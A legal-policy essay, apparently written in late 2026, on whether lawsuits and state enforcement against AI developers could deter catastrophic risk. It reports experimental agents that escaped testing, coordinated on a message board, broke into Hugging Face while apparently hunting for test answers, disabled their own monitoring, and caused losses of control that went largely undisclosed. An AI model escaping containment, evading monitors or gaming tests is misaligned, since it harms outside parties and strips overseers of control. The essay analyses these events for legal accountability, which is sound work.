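The argument that damages for past injuries deter catastrophes strongly enough rests mainly on the two kinds of harm having shared causes. The Raines, like many other families suing over suicides and killings, accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports that they link that decision to a rise in the company's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI replies that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on mental health, and that the model passed. If the families are right that OpenAI cut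 its safety tests short to beat a rival, it might do the same with a model that could help design a pathogen. Damages large enough to slow its launches would then reduce both dangers.

The failures may also be technically similar. OpenAI presumably didn't want ChatGPT to encourage anyone's suicide, so if ChatGPT did, the company failed to control its model and its tests missed the problem. Ramakrishnan would treat a model that encourages a suicide and a model that steals on its own initiative as the same kind of malfunction, and would let a jury infer negligence from either.

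However, the harm happens in a very different way. A chatbot that flatters distressed teenagers hurts people one conversation at a time, and slightly worse luck would not have turned Adam Raine's death into a million deaths. The system in Weil's clinical trial example pursued a goal against its users' wishes and hid what it was doing, whereas a flattering chatbot gives users too much of what they seem to want. The remedies and the specialists who work on them also differ.

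OpenAI's results from retraining ChatGPT's default model in autumn 2025 also suggest a low elasticity. Unacceptable answers fell by about 90 percent on mental health but by only about 23 percent on violent wrongdoing. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an elasticity of about 0.25. The elasticity for catastrophic risk is probably much lower, because bad answers about violence are only a small part of that risk.

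The best reason to doubt that these suits would deter catastrophes is that companies can avoid them cheaply. In a discussion of his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil wrote that the punitive damages he proposes should apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. For harm to minors, the cheapest precaution may be an age check or a ban on users under 18, which would do nothing to contain an unreleased model. So even if a rushed launch contributed to a child's death and could one day contribute to a catastrophe, the company might prevent further deaths without slowing its launches. Weil acknowledges the general problem that companies could eliminate the warning shots without removing most of the danger.

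Lawsuits over adults' deaths are somewhat better candidates for deterring catastrophes, because OpenAI can't prevent those deaths by barring adults from ChatGPT. It would have to change how the chatbot behaves or test it more carefully. A lawsuit over a teenager's death could also help if documents proved that executives had overruled their safety staff to launch early, since the jury would then be punishing a decision that the company could repeat with a more dangerous model. Under *State Farm*, however, the jury still couldn't increase the award to punish the company for carelessness in containing a different model.

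The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits Weil's idea of a near miss much more closely, and the victim can still sue. The containment that would have prevented the attack might also help prevent a far worse one.

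## Lawsuits over harm to third parties and the testing of AI agents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The case concerns how OpenAI tests AI agents that it hasn't released, and the state can win without showing that ChatGPT harmed a child or anyone else who used it. No other state lawsuit so directly challenges a practice that bears on catastrophic risk. The youth-protection suits made California's case easier to bring, but the attack mattered far more.

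### When a chatbot's user attacks a stranger

Most of the children's cases concern people who used a chatbot and then harmed themselves. OpenAI also faces suits over a user's attack on other people. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. State authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about timing, location and weapons, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men he killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Reese Gourley, who survived, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

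These cases could set rules for much larger disasters. If a chatbot helped a user cause a cyberattack or an epidemic, a person injured in it would be in the same legal position as Chabba's widow, because the harm would have come through a user's actions rather than directly from the company.

OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn anyone about the gunman starts from an old rule that people don't normally have to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a particular woman, and then killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI can reply that it is not a therapist and that no employee was following the gunman's conversations.

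A 1997 Florida Supreme Court decision may help the plaintiffs more. It held that Kmart could be liable to a woman whose former boyfriend shot her with a rifle it had sold him while he was drunk. Her complaint was that Kmart had armed him, so she didn't need to show that it should have warned her. Chabba's widow can similarly argue that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, and that OpenAI did more than fail to report it. But the comparison depends on what the gunman typed, because a clerk can see that a customer is drunk, whereas a question about ammunition might come from a hunter. OpenAI could also argue that he would have found the same information with a search engine, so its chatbot made no difference.

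The widow argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger because, according to CyberScoop, its founders set it up as a nonprofit on the premise that its models would need strong guardrails to keep them from threatening humanity. That is evidence that OpenAI knew AI could be dangerous in general, but a judge will probably want evidence that it could have recognised the danger from this user. No court appears to have ruled by early December on OpenAI's request to dismiss her suit.

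In two other cases, OpenAI would find it harder to deny that the harm was foreseeable. It has said that it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the killings, and that it considered telling the police but decided the conversations didn't meet its threshold for doing so. Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats allegedly fed his delusions about his mother, whom he later killed. She was an identifiable victim, as in *Tarasoff*. The families would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot company owes a duty like a therapist's.

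Florida's attorney general has gone further than the families. He opened a criminal investigation in April, and his June lawsuit accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Aiding and abetting is hard to prove against a company with millions of customers. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by hosting the Islamic State's posts, because the company had treated the group like any other user. The ruling concerned a federal statute, but it drew on general principles that state judges also use. A state judge will hear Florida's case because a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

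### Safety promises that have nothing to do with children

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October focused their complaints on children, but much of the deception they allege would still apply if ChatGPT had no young users. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", and include bad tax advice among their examples of harm. The states also argue that OpenAI created a false impression of caution through its nonprofit status, which they say it has largely abandoned, and its unmet pledge of more computing power for safety research. They cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate.

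A deception claim can reach this far because the attorney general mainly has to show that a statement doesn't match the facts. Suppose Northlight's website also promises that the company tests every new model "in a sealed environment", but an engineer's email reveals that the environment had an open internet connection for months. The attorney general could sue over that promise even if no model had escaped and Maya had never existed. The attorney general would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, but a hospital that lets Northlight's agent into its computer systems could easily say that it did.

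Courts and regulators have used deception law in this way before. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, although nobody claimed the shoes were defective. That year the FTC also accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, its online sign-in service. The FTC knew of no breach, but Microsoft agreed to have an independent expert check its security programme every two years. A similar agreement with an AI company could cover how it contains unreleased models.

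The computing pledge is a weaker basis for a claim than it looks. The states presumably mean OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote, over the next four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people. Press reports in 2024 suggested that the team responsible got far less than its share, but the four years don't end until July 2027. Even if OpenAI breaks the promise, that isn't necessarily deception. The states may have to show that OpenAI never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. They would also have to show that ordinary ChatGPT users cared how the company allocated its computing power.

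Statements about tests OpenAI has already run are better targets, because a court can check whether they were true when the company made them.

### Iowa's separate count

Iowa is the only one of the eight states known to have added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Its attorney general, Brenna Bird, had made the factual case in August, when she led fifteen states in writing to OpenAI about the attack. She accused the company of releasing an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In the letter, which the Iowa Department of Justice published, the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

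Iowa sued under its Consumer Fraud Act, which forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. If the testing count rests on that law, it has a large advantage over a deception claim. A practice can be unfair even if the company never said anything about it, so a developer couldn't avoid such a claim by promising less.

The state would face two difficulties. First, Iowa defines an unfair practice as one that causes consumers substantial, unavoidable injury that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The known victims of the July attack were a company and people who stored data with it, and it isn't clear how many of them were consumers in Iowa. Second, the Act covers conduct connected with selling or advertising something, and OpenAI could argue that an experiment on an unreleased model isn't. Iowa could answer that OpenAI tests models to sell them. That is true, but the same reasoning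 would bring almost everything a company does under consumer law.

Even so, this count matters to anyone who hopes youth-protection suits will widen. A state put a claim about containing AI agents into the same lawsuit as claims about deceiving parents, so one judge will hear both and one settlement could resolve both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. California alleges that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions.

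The agents seem to have been cheating. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no damage to other customers' models or applications. OpenAI also reported that the agents had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

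The immediate harm was therefore modest, and Hugging Face might not recover much if it sued for damages. The states were alarmed by how little control OpenAI seemed to have. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

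California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked public information websites, databases of widely used code, and foreign government databases holding health records. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to the state more than 80 losses of control, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27.

### California's two claims

California's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Janet Mangini used the same law to challenge the Joe Camel cigarette ads. OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Under its fraud theory, the state alleges that both statements were false.

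Part of this theory relies on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling catastrophic risks. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring the framework calls for. Developers have usually treated such policies as voluntary. If a judge agrees that breaking one can deceive the public, a state could sue a developer for ignoring its own safety rules, even if no law required them. The danger is that companies will respond by writing vaguer policies. OpenAI could argue that the framework describes its aims and that few customers have ever read it.

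California could also argue that the attack was unlawful because it broke laws against unauthorised access to computers. Those laws usually require the offender to know what it is doing, and OpenAI says it didn't know. But that claim also helps the state show that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

California also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. It argues that governments, businesses and people who depend on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. This theory is useful against a risk that has barely materialised, because a judge can order a defendant to end a dangerous condition before it does most of its damage, instead of leaving the state to seek compensation after a disaster.

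California's courts have been fairly receptive to nuisance claims. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes, where it could poison young children. The companies eventually paid $305 million towards removing it. Judges elsewhere have been more sceptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law was not meant for harm from lawful products.

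OpenAI's case differs from both because the alleged nuisance is an activity on the company's own premises that caused trouble outside them, rather than a product that people bought. That is closer to the smoke and noise that nuisance law traditionally covered. But California will have to show that the danger continues. In the lead paint case, the paint was still on the walls when the judge ruled, whereas OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring since July. California's best evidence may be OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable their monitoring.

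OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some basis. CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. These disclosures would help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. They wouldn't help OpenAI against the deception claim, because a company can't defend a false statement by showing that its rivals have the same problem. OpenAI also told Boone that it had created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

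Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, compared the case to ordinary product safety. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that companies mustn't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy." The comparison is imperfect, because carmakers know how to build a safe test track and regulators can recognise one, but nobody has established how much isolation is enough for an agent that is better than most people at finding ways out. That makes it harder for California to prove that OpenAI fell below a recognised standard, though failing to notice hundreds of agents at work for days would look bad under almost any standard.

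### How much did the children's cases contribute?

California isn't among the states suing OpenAI over children, and its new case doesn't depend on theirs. The case's two legal theories would have been available even if no family had sued Character.AI.

The order of events also suggests that the attack was decisive. Families had been suing chatbot companies since October 2024, and Kentucky and Florida had sued by June 2026. None of those suits is known to have challenged how a developer contains unreleased models. Florida came closest, alleging that OpenAI rushed its safety tests, but that claim concerned a product already on the market. Iowa and California both sued over agent testing within four months of the July attack. The attack gave the states an identifiable victim and evidence that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing might be false.

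The children's cases probably contributed most through the officials who worked on them and the methods they learned. Bird had joined the August 2025 letter warning AI companies about harm to children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), and a year later she was leading the states' response to the hack. When the agents escaped, 42 states were already investigating OpenAI, and their subpoena covered its testing and safety teams as well as its treatment of minors. Nicklas Akers, one of the senior lawyers on California's complaint, also worked on the state's case against Meta. Officials who had spent years preparing that case knew how to compare a technology company's public promises with its internal records.

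Bonta also had influence over OpenAI that depended less on protecting children. As attorney general he supervises California's charities, and in 2025 he had to decide whether to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which a nonprofit controlled. He let the plan proceed after OpenAI signed a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The children's cases still had some effect on the negotiation. In September 2025, while reviewing the plan, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general wrote to OpenAI about Adam Raine's death and Soelberg's killing of his mother, and said its safeguards hadn't worked. It is unclear from the letter alone how much it changed the terms.

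A private suit that four nonprofits filed on 12 November is more directly connected to the children's cases. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. One of the four, Heat Initiative, is a children's online safety group. The nonprofits' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta over harm to young users. The people who fought the social media cases have moved on to catastrophic risk, much as supporters of the entry-point argument hoped. But their complaint, too, begins with the July attack.

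California would probably have sued without the youth cases, though perhaps later and with a less experienced team. The youth cases more plausibly led to Iowa's count, because the state was already preparing a lawsuit against OpenAI and could add the attack to it. Without the attack, probably neither state would have sued over containment in 2026.

### What a judge could order

California wants court orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation.

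The penalties could be negligible. If the judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which OpenAI spends in about five minutes. The total would be far larger if the judge instead counted misleading statements. A false assurance that reached a million Californians could in theory cost $5 billion, although judges seldom impose anything near the maximum. The state's financial leverage therefore comes from what OpenAI told the public, but the orders about testing are what matter for safety.

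An order that only told OpenAI to test its models safely would be too vague. A judge could more easily require an outside engineer to confirm, before each test of hacking ability, that the agents have no route to the internet. The judge could also require OpenAI to keep complete logs, to report any escape to the state within a few days, and to have someone with the authority to stop the test watch it. The table gives a rough estimate of how far such orders might extend.

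| Practice | Connection to California's case | Could a judge order a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents during tests | Central to both claims | Yes, if the state wins |
| Monitoring agents during tests | OpenAI promised it publicly | Yes, if the state wins |
| Reporting losses of control | OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80 | Probably, for a limited period |
| Monitoring agents that OpenAI uses internally | The state cites agents that disabled their monitoring | Perhaps |
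| Removing a model's safeguards for a test | The state alleges that this added to the danger | Conditions are more likely than a ban |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Slight, unless OpenAI misled people about it | Unlikely |
| Deciding to train or release a more capable model | Background to the case | Very unlikely |
| Other developers' testing | They aren't defendants | No |

A judge would need to take particular care with an order about safeguards. California objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections when it experiments with its models. But to learn the worst a model can do, a developer has to test it without the protections that would make it refuse. If a judge banned such tests, OpenAI might not learn what its models could do until someone else found out. Running the tests in strict isolation would deal with the danger and still let the company look for dangerous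 capabilities.

In a settlement, OpenAI might accept a permanent outside monitor to avoid a public trial, and California might ask that the monitor cover every dangerous test, including tests of biological knowledge. Such a settlement would still govern only how OpenAI tests its models. If an agent passed every test in a perfectly sealed environment, the case would not stop OpenAI from training one ten times as capable.

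The four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, are seeking that decision. They argue that several practices are unlawful in themselves, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Their complaint quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Chabba's widow and California use OpenAI's warnings in a similar way. Each time this works, executives have another reason not to voice their fears publicly.

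The nonprofits must overcome two obstacles before a judge considers those warnings. The first is that private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is suing over, but the defendants will surely contest whether the nonprofits qualify. The second and more serious obstacle is that California judges can decline to decide a case under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy that belongs with legislators or regulators. A request that five of the world's largest AI developers stop building new models is a very strong candidate for such a refusal.

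Developers can also stop training voluntarily. On 25 September, a few weeks before Iowa sued, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. It ended the pause on 1 October and didn't need a judge's permission to do so.

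## Laws that could widen, narrow or close this route

Congress could close most of this route with one statute, as it did for lawsuits against gun makers in 2005. As of early December 2026, it had neither shielded AI developers from lawsuits nor made them easier to sue. States have done more. California lets people sue if they are injured by a violation of its rules for companion chatbots. It also requires the largest developers to follow their own published policies on catastrophic risk, but only the attorney general can collect penalties for violations.

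Lawsuits often lead to legislation. Megan Garcia campaigned for California's chatbot law while her own case was pending. In September 2025 she and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee about their sons. Thirteen days later the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, joined Dick Durbin in introducing a bill to let victims sue AI companies. A new law can help the next plaintiff, because jurors can ask whether a company did what the statute required instead of deciding what a careful company would do. But companies that fear losing in court can also lobby legislators for protection from these suits.

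### How gun makers won immunity

New Orleans sued the gun industry in October 1998, a few weeks before the national tobacco settlement, with help from lawyers who had sued cigarette companies. Chicago followed in November, and more than thirty cities and counties eventually brought similar suits. Some of these governments blamed gun makers for leaving out safety devices that would stop a child from firing a gun. Others argued that the makers created a public nuisance by continuing to supply dealers who armed criminals.

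Judges dismissed many of these suits, but gun makers were small companies and said the legal bills could ruin them even if they won. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson signed an agreement with the Clinton administration to fit locks to its guns and supervise its dealers more closely, but no other major maker did. Gun owners boycotted the company, and its British parent sold it the next year for $15 million.

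The gun industry and the National Rifle Association had more success with legislators. More than thirty states passed laws limiting such suits. In 2004, gun-control supporters in the US Senate attached a renewal of the assault weapons ban to an immunity bill, which led the bill's own backers to vote it down. Republicans gained seats that November, and the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act became law in October 2005.

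The Act bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over harm from someone else's criminal or unlawful use of a gun, and it required courts to dismiss pending cases of this kind. It allows claims over some design defects, but not when the shooting was a deliberate act that amounted to a crime. In 2009 the Illinois Supreme Court applied that limit to a case in which a 13-year-old had shot and killed his friend with his father's pistol, believing it was unloaded. The court ruled that the friend's parents could not sue Beretta over the pistol's design.

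Another exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to sue Remington over its advertising under Connecticut's consumer-protection statute. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Deception claims may similarly be the hardest part of AI litigation for Congress to remove.

The AI cases most like the gun cases are those in which a user attacks someone else. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models. Depending on its wording, such a rule could end the suit by Tiru Chabba's widow over the Florida State shooting and protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist make a weapon. It would affect the Raines' case much less, because their son's death did not involve a crime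 by a third party.

AI companies have more money than gun makers had, but they lack a comparable group of customers who vote on the issue. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

### Limits on liability for mass harm

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The bill would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, a developer could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

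Suppose Northlight's carelessness allows its model to help someone kill 200 people. Under SB 3444, the victims' families might recover nothing from Northlight, while Maya's parents could still sue over one injured child. The bill would therefore remove liability in cases where a developer already has too little reason to be careful.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce serious risks and help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and it also covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it does not appear to have become law. Illinois legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent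 audits.

Other states have considered different liability rules. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable to injured people who weren't users of the model, even if the developer had been careful, as AI Frontiers explained. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers that complied with outside safety standards. Neither bill passed that year.

### State laws that plaintiffs can use

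The table shows how much more directly a family can use a chatbot law than a frontier-safety law.

| Law | Main duties | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A protocol for suicidal users; break reminders and limits on sexual material for known minors | Anyone injured by a violation |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | A protocol for suicidal users; reminders that the companion isn't human | The attorney general |
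| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a catastrophic-risk framework; report serious incidents | The attorney general, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline | The attorney general, for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 243, an injured person can ask for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Suppose Northlight knew Maya was 15 and failed to give her the required break reminder on 120 nights. If a judge counted each night as a separate violation, she could claim $120,000 under the per-violation measure. Her hospital bills alone might exceed that, so the $1,000 minimum matters more to children whose losses are hard to measure in dollars. OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT is a "companion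 chatbot", which covers systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk much more directly. It forbids large developers to make materially false statements about that risk and penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. Employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers, but the law gives the public no direct right to sue.

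A private plaintiff might try to use SB 53 indirectly, through California's Unfair Competition Law. In 1998 the state's highest court let a group use that law against shops accused of selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal statute against such sales gave the group no right to sue. But SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its penalties, and a judge could conclude that legislators wanted no private enforcement. The plaintiff would also need to have lost money or property.

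SB 53 also would not support a negligence per se claim in most suits over a child's death, because the injury usually has to be of the kind the broken law was meant to prevent. SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A victim of such a disaster could make the argument more easily than Adam Raine's parents could.

The law also has a gap relevant to the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report a loss of control only if someone dies or is physically injured, although they must report some incidents in which a model deceives them even if no one is hurt. This is one reason the older, broader laws behind California's suit against OpenAI still matter.

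Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both a chatbot's advice and the actions of an escaped agent, but plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

### Bills in Congress that would help plaintiffs

Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. A plaintiff could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express warranty or selling an unreasonably dangerous system, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. According to the National Law Review, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years, and the bill would cover harm that happened before it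 became law. Companies would probably challenge that provision as unfair.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so it is meant to set a minimum. It would help victims of a harmful agent as well as families like Maya's, but a claim would still require an injury. As of August 2026, the bill had made no recorded progress beyond its introduction. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, when Durbin also retires.

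Two narrower proposals from the same senators have received attention more recently. One, introduced on 16 November, would stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force cases about minors harmed online into arbitration. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told a hearing that a right to sue means little if the case "ends in secret arbitration". The other proposal would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Senators have put it into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

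The House passed its own child-safety package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that key senators gave it little chance in its current form. They mainly object that it omits a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act includes one, and an earlier version passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, as Brooks Pierce's *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum* notes. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote the Senate bill, called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

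Supporters and critics disagree about how the KIDS Act would affect lawsuits. A supporter quoted by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, said the act preserves parents' ability to seek justice in court. Critics cited by Tech Policy Press fear it would make suits over design features harder. The Record reported that the act doesn't block stricter state laws, which favours the supporters' view. A company that had followed the federal rules could still tell a jury that it met the national standard, which wouldn't normally defeat a negligence claim but might persuade some jurors.

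The duty of care in the Senate bill could help plaintiffs by giving juries a standard to use in their cases, although the bill leaves enforcement of that duty to the FTC. The bill mainly targets social media, games and similar services, so it might not cover chatbots. The KIDS Act has separate provisions on chatbots. Neither bill addresses how a developer contains an unreleased model.

### Europe's new product-liability rules

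The European Union's revised product-liability directive treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's own servers. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and imposes strict liability for defects. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and the directive removes countries' option to cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products.

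European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a company's files than American courts have. Under the directive, a person who presents a plausible case can ask a judge to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. That could help a family that can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

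The directive may also let claimants rely on breaches of safety regulation in private lawsuits. It requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The victim of a disaster could therefore argue that a model was defective because its developer breached that duty, though no court has tested this argument.

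Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face could not, and the directive doesn't cover a model that its developer has never put on the market or into service. Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also distinguishes software from information. In 2021 the EU's top court held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is no different, and families would answer, as in American cases, that they are suing over the chatbot's design.

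In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. Damages awards also tend to be smaller in Europe than in the United States, and most EU countries don't allow punitive damages. The directive could still matter to American developers because it applies to what they sell in Europe, and documents disclosed in European cases might help plaintiffs elsewhere if a court allows their release.

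### Preemption since December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. An order can't displace state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not supposed to displace state laws on child safety, but the order made no similar exception for ordinary tort claims.

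Congress has considered several versions since then.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Child-safety laws | Ordinary tort claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Mostly spared if they concern use | Spared as general law | Discussion draft, since revised |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Some state AI laws | Part of the negotiation | Unclear | No known deal |
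| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Expressly spared | Mostly spared | In House committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Unknown | Unknown | No published text known |

In June the White House offered to back the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and a law against AI imitations of people in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). Child-safety groups were uncomfortable with the trade, and officials disagreed about how broad the preemption should be (Axios, *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, 2026). The child-safety movement had gained enough influence to be offered a deal, but the deal meant giving up other people's protections.

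The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited a model that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

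Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors, and the Commerce Department could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report losses of control even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than SB 53. State attorneys general could request reports and could sue over violations for up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the US attorney general sued over the same breach of the audit rules, the state's case would have to pause during the federal case.

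Those federal rules would replace the parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 that cover the same subjects, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Licensed auditors, but not developers, would also get near-total immunity if a risk they had assessed led to a disaster. A victim could sue them only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

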